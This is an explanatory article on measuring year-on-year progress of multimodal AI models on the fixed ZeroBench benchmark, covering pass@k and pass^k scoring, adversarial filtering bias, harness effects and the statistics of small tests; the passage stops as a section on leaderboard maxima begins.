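# Tracking the year-on-year progress of multimodal AI models on a fixed hard benchmark

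## What a fixed hard benchmark is and how its scores are counted

A fixed hard benchmark is a set of difficult test questions that stays the same while developers release new AI models. If nothing else about the test changes, an evaluator can give the questions to a model from 2025 and a model from 2026 and treat the difference in their scores as progress. Other parts of the test often do change, and much of the work of tracking progress is identifying those changes.

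Multimodal models take images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as text. Papers also call them LMMs, MLLMs or vision-language models. A typical one cuts an image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes those together with the numbers that represent the words of the question. It then writes an answer. For instance, a user can photograph a restaurant menu and ask what one of every dish would cost.

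A benchmark is a set of questions plus a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a model scores 20% on the 2025 edition of a test, and its successor scores 30% on a 2026 edition with new questions. We can't tell from the two scores alone whether the successor is better or the new questions are easier. Running the old model on the new questions would help, but providers withdraw old models. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models count objects, lost one of its nine models this way before its last control experiments. If the questions stay fixed, the old model's score can still be compared with newer ones after the model is withdrawn.

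The questions also have to be hard. If the best model already gets 97 out of 100, later models can improve by at most three points. The gap between the best score so far and the highest attainable score is called the headroom. The highest attainable score can be lower than 100%. If four of the 100 questions have wrong reference answers, a model that answers every question correctly will score 96.

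A benchmark is saturated when it has no headroom left. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models' scores are near the ceiling and too close to tell apart statistically. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, a test on which every model scores about 2% is stagnated, but it may separate models again once a better kind of model arrives. The definition of saturation does not include matching human performance, because two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

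One way to leave room for scores to rise is adversarial filtering, in which designers try candidate questions on chosen existing models and keep only those the models get wrong. The main example is *ZeroBench* (February 2025), which describes using this method to build a set of 100 visual questions. This selection produces very low starting scores, so they are weak evidence of how poorly the models see in general. The scores can also vary between runs. If a model solves a question one time in five and the designers try it once, the question has an 80% chance of being kept, and the same model may solve it on a later run.

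### Counting attempts

A model can give different answers to the same question, because it usually produces text by drawing each next piece at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. Even at temperature zero some variation remains, for example from the way a provider groups requests on its machines, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice guide from a body that brings together nine countries and the European Union. So an evaluator has to choose a number of attempts and a way of counting them. There are three common measures:

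- pass@1 is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in a single attempt.
- pass@5 is the share that it answers correctly in at least one of five attempts.
- pass^5 (read "pass hat five") is the share that it answers correctly in all five attempts. The ZeroBench site calls this 5/5 reliability.

Evaluators often make more attempts than the measure needs and then estimate it. Let n be the number of attempts at a question, c the number of correct ones, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The usual estimators for one question are

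pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. The first formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who needed it for programming problems. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, where a single success in several tries is not much use to the customer.

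Both formulas count the possible groups of k attempts, of which there are C(n, k) when the model makes n attempts. C(n−c, k) of these groups contain only wrong answers, and the rest contain at least one right answer. Pass@k is the share of groups with at least one right answer, and pass^k is the share with only right answers, of which there are C(c, k). If there are fewer than k wrong or right attempts, the corresponding count is zero. For k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, the plain success rate.

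Computing pass@k as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the success rate, gives estimates that are too low on average, as Chen and colleagues show. With ten attempts and two correct, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, while this shortcut gives 67%. A single unbiased estimate can still be much too high or too low. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, the unbiased estimates would average out to the true value, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a question with success probability p.

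If the evaluator makes exactly k attempts at each task, the formulas reduce to simple counting. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks with eight attempts at each, defines pass^8 as the share of tasks with eight successes and pass@8 as the share with at least one. With five attempts at each visual question, pass@5 minus pass^5 is the share of questions that the model got right one to four times.

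All of this assumes that the attempts are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that, in practice, earlier attempts must leave nothing behind that later ones could use. For a visual question, each attempt should start from the original image and an empty workspace, without files such as enlarged crops saved during an earlier attempt.

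Now take a question that a model solves half the time. The chance of five failures in a row is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, so the question counts under pass@5 with probability 97%. The chance of five successes in a row is also 1 in 32, so it counts under pass^5 with probability 3%. The same arithmetic for other success rates looks like this:

| Chance of success per attempt | Counts under pass@5 | Counts under pass^5 |
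|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

As a model improves on a given question, pass@5 rises mostly while the model still fails more often than it succeeds, whereas pass^5 barely rises until the model is mostly right. Two evaluators tracking the same model family over a year could therefore report a large gain or almost none, depending on which measure they used.

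pass@1 on its own also hides something. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every question half the time. The first will score about 50% on pass@5 and on pass^5 as well. The second will score about 97% and 3%.

Pass@5 can overstate a model's ability. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is equivalent to letting an oracle who already knows the right answer pick the best of k attempts. A programmer often has such an oracle, because tests can check the code, but someone who asks how many cars are in a photograph usually doesn't. Guessing can also raise the score. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guesses reach a pass@5 of 76%. Guessing is much harder with free-form answers, though if the true count is 32, a model that answers 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 still gets credit. Chen and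 colleagues also found that higher temperatures work best for large k, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a right one. An evaluator may therefore run pass@1 and pass@5 at different temperatures, in which case the pass@1 score is not the average of the same five attempts.

### The set-up around the model

The set-up of a test run is everything around the model: the prompt, the image size, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through before it answers), the tools, the number of attempts and the grading.

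Suppose an evaluator asks a model to count the cars in an aerial photograph of a town, 10,000 pixels on each side. In a no-tool run, the model gets the photograph and the question and replies with a number. But a model takes in only a few million pixels per image, so the photograph has to be shrunk first. *GeoScope* (Deng, Jiang et al., 2026) puts the reduction at a factor of at least five per side, which reduces a car 15 pixels long to two or three pixels. In a tool run, the same model may execute code or crop and enlarge the image. It can crop the main car park, 2,000 pixels on each side, which fits within the limit at full resolution. Each car there keeps its 15 pixels, so the model gets a usable picture of it, which it doesn't in the no-tool run.

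Cropping can also make the count more or less accurate, depending on the image and on how the model uses the crop tool. Models tend to undercount crowded views, so counting the parts of an image separately and adding up the results recovers some of the missing objects. But Deng and colleagues found that a model typically reports one or two objects in a part that contains none, so a fine grid over a nearly empty photograph will produce too many cars.

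Some software has to carry out the crops. This is the harness, the part of the set-up that feeds the model its task, runs its tools and collects its answer. The one that Jia and colleagues built for counting works as follows:

1. The model receives the image, the question and a list of tools. It can put a numbered tag at a point, enlarge a region, grey out objects it has counted, or lay a grid over the image.
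2. It replies with one command, and the harness carries the command out.
3. The harness returns the altered image. After a tagging command it also asks the model to check for missed objects and double tags.
4. The loop repeats until the model answers or has used six tool calls. In the latter case the harness asks once more for a number, and if none comes it takes the number of tags as the answer.

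None of these tools recognises anything in an image, so the model has to do that itself. But the people who wrote the harness chose the six-call limit, the request to check and the fallback at the end, and any of these choices can change the final score.

Many papers call the harness a "scaffold", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the software that runs the test from the software that lets the model act. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. They accept two kinds of comparison between models. Evaluators can run every model in the same fixed harness, which gives a clean ranking but only for that harness. Or they can run every model in each of several harnesses (a factorial design) and work out how much of the variation in scores comes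 from the model and how much from the harness. Their argument concerns long tasks with many steps. The harness has fewer chances to affect the score when a model answers a single question about a photograph than when it repeatedly crops and checks the image.

Elicitation means choosing a set-up that brings out what a model can already do. This is difficult in a record kept over several years, because a prompt written for a 2025 model may hold back a 2026 model, but if each model gets its own best prompt, the scores no longer come from the same test. The International Network recommends always keeping the grading the same and fixing the rest of the set-up as strictly as the evaluation's purpose requires. It also warns against tuning the set-up on the questions that produce the final score, and suggests holding back 20–30% of the questions for that score as a starting point. On a 100-question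 test, that is only 20 to 30 questions.

The sample code on the ZeroBench site prompts the model to put its final answer in curly braces and accepts only an exact match with the reference answer. If the reference answer is "42", a response of "42 cars" is marked wrong. The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a free-form answer matches the reference. A judge can accept "42 cars", but it can also make mistakes, and Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* warns that the choice of judge can have a sizable effect on the score.

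### Five reasons for a change in score

When a new release scores higher than the previous one on the same benchmark, the change can come from five things:

1. The model, which may really be better at reading images or at reasoning about them.
2. The set-up, if the newer run had larger images, a crop tool, more reasoning effort or a better prompt.
3. The grading, if the evaluator switched from exact matching to an LLM judge, or from one judge to another.
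4. Leaked or corrected questions. A leak leads to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A correction changes the reference answer or the question itself.
5. Chance, since a second run of the same model can give a different score. Confidence intervals put a size on this.

Correcting errors makes a fixed benchmark slightly less fixed, but leaving them in is worse. Hard tests are especially exposed to errors because a question that no model ever solves may be very difficult or may have a wrong reference answer. Anthropic advises developers that if a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken. If only the reference answer changes and the evaluator has kept the old models' answers, the evaluator can just regrade them. If the question changes, the old models have to answer it again, and the new version needs its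 own label.

Several of these causes often occur together, as a developer may release a new model along with new tools and a new default reasoning effort. Running old and new models under one protocol helps isolate the effect of the model. Running one model under several set-ups helps isolate the effect of the set-up, and applying several graders to the same answers does the same for grading. Auditing the questions and testing models on fresh ones help assess the effects of leaks and corrections, and repeating runs helps assess how much scores vary by chance.

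## A year of ZeroBench results under one protocol

The ZeroBench team kept an unusually clean record of progress because it ran every model itself under one protocol. It tested 20 models for the benchmark's release in February 2025 and 26 newer ones over the following year, for a total of 46.

### The questions

The designers wrote every question by hand, reviewed them and kept the 100 that were hard enough for existing models. Other researchers later searched the set for errors. The designers kept the set small to limit the cost of testing models that reason at length before answering, which are expensive to run.

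One example on the ZeroBench site shows a menu and asks what it would cost, in Hong Kong dollars, to order every item once, ignoring any deals. The model has to find each item, read its price and add up the prices. The menu has at least 23 items, and one misread price normally makes the total wrong. If a model reads each price correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it reads all 23 correctly 9% of the time. At 95% per price, this rises to 31%.

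Another example shows a set of weights. The model must count the dumbbells, add up the weight of those between 5 and 15 pounds, count the kettlebells, and add up their weight. Its answer is the sum of these four results, so it scores nothing if it gets only three of them right.

To give some credit for partial success, the team also wrote 334 easier subquestions for steps in the main questions. For the menu, the subquestions cover the total number of items, the number in each column, and the prices of items 1, 22 and 23. For the weights, they cover the two counts and the weight of each green kettlebell. The team scores the subquestions separately from the main questions.

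### The protocol

The prompt tells the model to think step by step and put its final answer in curly braces. The exact-match check ignores capitalization and uses only the last pair of braces, and a response without braces counts as wrong. The rule is the same for every model, but it slightly favors those that follow formatting instructions better.

For pass@1, the team used a temperature of zero. For pass@5 and pass^5, it ran five further attempts at a temperature of 0.7. It also set top-p to 0.95, so the model draws only from the most likely pieces of text that together make up 95% of the probability.

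Some models don't allow these settings. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another hard benchmark, reports that OpenAI's o1 accepts only a temperature of 1.0. The o1 results on ZeroBench must therefore come from somewhat different settings, as will those of any later model with a fixed temperature, even if one team runs every evaluation itself.

### Results at release

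All 20 models scored 0% on pass@1, and none answered any question correctly on all five attempts. Of the 19 models with a pass@5 score, four solved no questions, 14 solved one to three, and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking solved seven. With 100 questions per model, that is 32 successes out of a possible 1,900.

The subquestions spread the models out much more, as this selection from the site's table shows:

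| Model | Main questions, pass@5 | Subquestions, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 2% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 3% | 22.5% |
| o1 pro | no score | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 21.2% |
| o1 | 0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | 7% | 19.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 14.5% |
| Pixtral | 3% | 13.5% |
| Reka Edge | 1% | 3.4% |

The best model on the subquestions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, answered 81 of the 334 correctly. The site lists Claude 3 Sonnet at 16.25% and Pixtral at 13.50%, although both answered 49 correctly, so its percentages are not the counts divided by 334. It probably calculates the share of correct subquestions within each main question and averages those shares over the 100 main questions, which gives a subquestion more weight if its main question has few of them.

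The team found no clear advantage for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking did worse on the subquestions than the ordinary Gemini 2 Flash, and o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. That fits the examples above. The arithmetic in the menu question is easy once the model has the prices, but extra working doesn't help much if the model misread them.

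### Results over the following year

Among the models the team tested up to about early 2026, the best scores were 19% on pass@5 and 6% on pass^5. If the same model got both scores, it solved six questions on every attempt and another 13 on only some attempts.

Most of the remaining failures were in visual perception, particularly counting objects and recognising details. The menu and dumbbell questions depend most on these same skills, so the models had improved at them but were still not reliable.

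The best pass@5 score rose from 7% to 19% over the year. The 0% at the start of the year was a pass@1 score, so it isn't comparable with the 19%. The 0% was also partly a result of how the designers chose the questions.

### Why the starting score was zero

Adversarial filtering lets through some questions that a model solves only occasionally. If a model solves a question one time in ten, the question has a 90% chance of passing a filter based on a single attempt, and the model then has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five new attempts. The model's score can therefore rise above zero even though the model hasn't changed.

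The table below shows the average outcome for 100 candidate questions when one model attempts each once to filter them, then makes five new attempts at each remaining question.

| Chance of success per attempt | Questions that stay in | Solved at least once in five new attempts | Solved in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 37 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 48 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5.9 |

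Pass@5 counts as solved many of the questions that the model failed by bad luck, but pass^5 counts almost none, because the filter has already removed most of the questions that the model solves reliably. Whatever the success rate, at most about 7 in 100 candidate questions can pass the filter and then be answered correctly five times out of five. A pass^5 of 0% at release is therefore weak evidence about how many questions of this general kind the models could solve reliably. With several filtering models, a question stays in only if all of them fail it, so fewer stay in by luck. But if five models each had a one-in-ten chance of answering correctly, 59% of such questions would still stay in.

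In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a multiple-choice test about a scientific simulator, GPT-5.1 answered the same 200 questions four times. It got 42 right every time, 40 wrong every time, and the other 118 right in some runs and wrong in others. A filter that used a single run and kept the questions the model got wrong would keep the 40 it always missed plus, on average, between 30 and 89 of the inconsistent ones. The share of inconsistent questions is probably lower on ZeroBench, where a model can't pick the right option by chance.

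Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If you select cases because of an extreme result, the next result will usually be less extreme, since some of the first one was luck. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measured this effect in a benchmark that compares AI agents with and without added "skills". In the cases selected because skills seemed to do harm, success rates were on average 56 percentage points lower with skills. In trials not used for the selection, the same cases were only 10 points lower. Most of the apparent harm came from the selection, but some of it was real. Questions that survive filtering are likewise harder than the ones the designers threw out, but not quite as hard as a score of zero suggests.

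Humanity's Last Exam shows something similar with actual filtering models. It has 2,500 questions, about 14% of them with images. A question with a free-form answer was accepted only if every model the organisers tested got it wrong. When they later ran those models on the finished set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

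Randomness may not be the whole explanation. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and under the rule these could be included even if one of the models got them right. The judge also changed, from GPT-4o during filtering to o3-mini in the final evaluation. Either could account for a few points, about the size of the scores in question.

### Filtering models against later models

Besides the effect of luck, filtering removes the questions that suit the particular models used as the filter, which puts those models at a disadvantage that later models don't have.

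Suppose there are 400 candidate questions and two models that can each reliably solve half of them, with no relation between which questions each model solves. The designers keep only the 200 questions that the first model fails. On that set, the first model scores 0% and the second scores about 50%. If the second model came out a year later, the chart would show a huge improvement, even though the two models are equally good. If both models solved the same half, the second would also score 0%. Real models fall between these two cases because they share some weaknesses but not others.

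In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on four sets of language questions. They filtered each set once with each of 18 models and scored all 18 on what was left. Stronger filtering models generally made the sets harder for all the models, as designers want. But nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used a version of that model, and none rose. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filtering models' scores to judge how hard a filtered test is.

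These were small models by current standards, but a newer experiment gives a similar result. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and showed models only the four options, to test whether they could pick the answer without the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried each item eight times with the options shuffled, and Ovcharov removed any item it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items.

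Most of the other models Ovcharov tried scored close to chance, so the filter worked against many models besides Haiku, but it failed against a few stronger ones. This makes the gap between Haiku and GPT-5.6 hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 is probably better at spotting the right option, but the filter also lowered Haiku's score and not GPT-5.6's.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report evidence on the other side in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. They started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check for bias, they repeated the selection with six of the seven models at a time and scored the one left out. Models in the middle of the field came within three points of the average of the other six. The strongest model scored about 21 points above that average, but it had also been well ahead on the unfiltered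 questions.

This filter is far milder than ZeroBench's. It removes only the questions that every model gets right, so every model loses the same number of correct answers. ZeroBench's filter removes every question that any of the models gets right, so each model loses all of its correct answers in that round. I expect much more bias from ZeroBench's filter, and the result from Taiwan doesn't rule that out.

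Designers can limit the damage by naming the filtering models and treating their scores separately. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test with images, started with 68,214 questions and kept the 3,466 that four named models all failed, so users can leave those four out of a trend. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) treats its three screening models separately for one of its tests, describing their scores as "low by construction" and reporting results for eight others. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also screened its questions with models but doesn't name them, and acknowledges that the effect on its rankings is unknown.

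The rise from 7% to 19% on ZeroBench is a much better estimate of the year's progress than a rise from 0% to 19%, but it is still imperfect. Any release model used in the filtering probably has a pass@5 that is too low compared with later models, which would make the gain look too big. But the 7% is the highest of 19 scores, and no other release model scored above 3%. With only 100 questions, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking could quite possibly have reached 7% by luck, which would make the gain look too small.

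The comparison among the 26 later models is fairer, because none of them existed at the time of the original filtering. A new model could still be at a disadvantage if it comes from the same family as a filtering model and has inherited its weaknesses.

### What the subquestions add

When every model scores zero on the main questions, subquestion scores can still show which models are closer to solving them. A main question usually requires several correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability s, and the steps are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability s^k.

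ZeroBench has an average of 3.34 subquestions per main question. If these were all the steps, and a model had to get every one right with independent chances on each, a model scoring 24.3% on the subquestions would solve about 1% of the main questions, which is close to the actual result at release. A model scoring 50% would solve 10%, and one scoring 70% would solve 30%. Steady improvement on the subquestions would therefore appear on a chart of main scores as a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

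These numbers are rough. The menu question has subquestions for only three of its 23 or more prices, so answering all the subquestions correctly is much easier than getting the total right. Steps also differ in difficulty, and a model that misreads one part of a blurry image will often misread the next.

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, found this pattern in a text-only test. Its 100 questions take up to seven steps to answer. For example, a model might have to work out a lunar calendar date from a holiday and a remark about someone's birthday. Models trained with less than a certain amount of computation scored close to zero, and scores climbed steeply above that threshold. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the weaker models' accuracy on each step, leaving out the top five models. The line predicted the stronger models' accuracy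 on every step except the last.

The last step in one half of the test was a simple division, which is hardly a new ability for a large model. Son and colleagues therefore suggest that the sudden rise comes from errors that accumulate over the steps. If this hypothesis also holds for images, subquestion scores would show progress earlier than main scores do.

Subquestions make the task easier in one respect, because they spell out the steps. In the menu question, the model has to work out for itself that it needs every price and should check how many items there are. This may be one reason the main-question and subquestion rankings at release differ. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking came first on the main questions by pass@5 but ninth on the subquestions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 led on the subquestions but solved two main questions with five attempts at each.

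## How much a 100-question test can tell

ZeroBench's best scores after a year, 19% on pass@5 and 6% on pass^5, come from five attempts at each of 100 questions. Another five attempts, or another 100 questions by the same designers, would probably have given slightly different scores. A confidence interval shows how large such differences are likely to be. A good method for 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repetitions.

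Many developers print the highest score in bold and report no statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any. The statistical methods now in use come largely from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a benchmark as an experiment. The questions are a sample from a much larger hypothetical set, and the score estimates how the model would do on the whole set.

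### An interval for one score

Miller starts with the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 6 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 2.4 points and the interval runs from 1.3% to 10.7%.

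This formula works badly for small tests and low scores. If a model gets no answers correct, the standard error is zero, which implies that the model can never solve such a question. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many tests with known true scores. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. Arawjo's simulations of tests with 15 to 100 questions also favor the Wilson interval for a single score based on right-or-wrong answers.

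The Wilson interval contains every true success rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. Its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 19 correct answers out of 100, this is

(0.19 + 0.0192 ± 1.96 × √(0.001539 + 0.000096)) / 1.0384

or (0.2092 ± 0.0793) / 1.0384, which gives 12.5% and 27.8%.

| Correct out of 100 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
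|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 3.7% |
| 6 | 1.3 to 10.7% | 2.8 to 12.5% |
| 7 | 2.0 to 12.0% | 3.4 to 13.7% |
| 19 | 11.3 to 26.7% | 12.5 to 27.8% |

A model that scores zero could still have a true success rate of up to nearly 4%. A model with a rate of 3.7% would get all 100 questions wrong about 2% of the time.

### These questions or similar questions

An interval needs a definition of the true score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two, according to *New Report*, the announcement of the work by NIST, the US standards institute. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, so the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's attempts. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider range of questions like them, so the choice of questions adds uncertainty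 too.

Two hypothetical models could both average 10% on a 100-question test in different ways. The steady model always solves the same 10 questions and never solves the others. The erratic model solves each of 20 questions half the time and never solves the other 80.

| Standard error of the score | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 questions, one attempt each | 0 | 2.2 points |
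| These 100 questions, average of five attempts | 0 | 1.0 points |
| Similar questions, one attempt each | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Similar questions, average of five attempts | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |

Repeating the test does not reduce the steady model's error, which comes entirely from the choice of questions. It does reduce the erratic model's error, but even with unlimited attempts the error for similar questions would still be 2.0 points, which only more questions can reduce.

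The Wilson interval includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it is too wide for anyone who only wants to know how a model does on these 100. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, says this narrower aim is rarely the right one. It suits a driving theory test with published questions, or a set of important unsolved problems, where the particular questions matter. ZeroBench's individual answers, such as the total of a menu, matter little in themselves. People follow the score to learn whether models are getting better at reading images, so the wider interval is usually the relevant one.

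Even that interval assumes that the questions are a random sample, and ZeroBench's are not, because they were written by hand and filtered. At best, the interval applies to other questions that the same people might have written and that would have passed the same filter.

Setting the temperature to zero, as ZeroBench does for pass@1, removes the randomness from a model's answers, but Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. On a true-or-false test, for example, a model's chance of success might vary evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, it would always get the questions with chances above 50% right and the others wrong. Its answers would no longer vary between attempts, but the variance between questions would triple, and repeating the test couldn't reduce it.

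### What consistency does to pass@5 and pass^5

The steady and erratic models both score 10% on pass@1. The steady model also scores 10% on pass@5 and pass^5, while the erratic one scores 19.4% on pass@5 and 0.6% on pass^5.

If a developer replaced the erratic model with the steady one, pass@5 would fall by half and pass^5 would rise enormously. More generally, when a model becomes more consistent, its chance of answering each question correctly moves towards 0 or 100%. If its average success rate stays the same, pass@5 falls and pass^5 rises. Changing the set-up can have the same effect without a new model, for example by having the model answer several times and submit its most common answer.

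On ZeroBench, the best pass@5 and the best pass^5 both rose over the year. If one model earned both of the later scores, the average success rate must have risen, because greater consistency alone would have lowered pass@5.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare models. The Wilson intervals for 7% and 19% overlap slightly, although the difference between the scores is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals also don't account for both models answering the same questions. The same questions tend to be easy or hard for different models, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation.

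For right-or-wrong answers, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. It uses only the questions on which the models differ. Here is an invented example, in which the older model scores 10% and the newer one 19%:

| | Newer model right | Newer model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older model right | 7 | 3 |
| Older model wrong | 12 | 78 |

The 85 questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better. Of the other 15, only the newer model gets 12 right and only the older model gets 3 right. If the models were equally good, each of these 15 questions would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be 3.5%. For small tests, Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives 2.1% here. Comparing the two scores, 10% and 19%, without pairing the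 questions gives 6.8%, which misses the conventional 5% threshold.

If the models kept the same scores but had only two correct answers in common, the newer model alone would be right on 17 questions and the older model alone on 8. The mid-p value would then be 7.6%. The scores alone therefore don't determine the mid-p value, so evaluators should publish the result for each question.

The test doesn't show how large the improvement is. To estimate that, Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary question to each side of the split before calculating the difference. In the example with the 12–3 split, the interval runs from 1 to 17 points. The newer model is probably better, but the data are consistent with both a very small improvement and a large one.

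For ZeroBench's pass@5 scores, the totals are enough. If the 19 questions solved by the later leader include all seven solved by the release leader, the questions that only one model solved split 12 to 0, which has a probability of 0.05% under equal ability. If they include none, the split is 19 to 7, with a probability of 2.9%. Any other overlap gives a probability between these two. For pass^5, the split is 6 to 0, with a probability of 3.1%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the year's gains. But these calculations assume the models were picked in advance, when they are actually the best of many, and don't correct for any handicap the filter gave the release models.

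### How small a difference the test can detect

Miller also gives a formula for the smallest true difference δ that a test is likely to detect:

δ = (z₁ + z₂) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between models A and B. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances due to randomness in their attempts, K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per question, and n is the number of questions. For a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ + z₂ is 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8.

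In Miller's example, with ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the attempts, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. With 100 questions, the smallest detectable difference under the same assumptions is 9.3 points. If each model's attempt variance is 1/6, Miller's example value, this rises to 18.7 points with one attempt per question and 11.8 points with five.

These values suit a test of medium difficulty, and scores vary less when they are low. Wang compared many pairs of models on existing tests and found that, with one attempt per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For models near 19% on 100 questions, that is 3.9 points. The measured scores have to differ by about 8 points to pass the 5% threshold, and the true difference has to be about 11 points for an 80% chance of passing it. For models near 6%, the figures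 are about 5 and 7 points. If next year's best model scored 24%, the test could not reliably distinguish it from this year's.

Halving the error takes four times as many questions. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) shows roughly this pattern with random samples from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. By the paper's criterion, the smallest detectable difference fell from 6.6 points with 50 questions to 4.4 with 100.

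Making questions very hard does not fully make up for having few of them. A model is unlikely to solve a very hard question by luck, and Wang agrees that one problem is enough if a model solves a famous open one. But we learn almost nothing from such a problem while every model fails it, and once models solve some of the questions in a hard test, comparisons of their scores are subject to the usual errors. The first correct answers on ZeroBench were therefore informative in a way that a later rise from 19 to 22 would not be.

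Wang also suggests getting more information from each question. Human examiners look at how a candidate reached an answer, while a benchmark usually records only whether the answer was right. ZeroBench's subquestions provide some of this extra information.

### Questions that share an image

The 334 subquestions provide less information than 334 unrelated questions would, because several of them usually concern the same image. If a model misreads two prices because the photograph is blurry, the second mistake adds little information. Statisticians call such a group of related questions a cluster.

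Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the squared standard error:

(1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster all right or all wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the answers within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

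The correction can be large. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test with about three.

ZeroBench also has about three subquestions per main question. For a model that gets 24% of the subquestions right, the standard error is 2.3 points if all the subquestions are independent, and about 4.3 points if the model gets each main question's subquestions either all right or all wrong. The true figure is probably in between. At release, the top four models on the subquestions were within about two points of each other, so their order is very weak evidence of which is better.

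Repeated attempts at one question also form a cluster. Five attempts at 100 questions produce 500 answers, and treating these as 500 independent questions would give the steady model a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 3.0. Evaluators should average the attempts at each question and then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that, when questions are clustered, even Miller's correction gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly.

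### The best of 46 models

A leaderboard draws attention to the highest score, which usually overstates the model's ability because it probably reflects good luck as well as ability.

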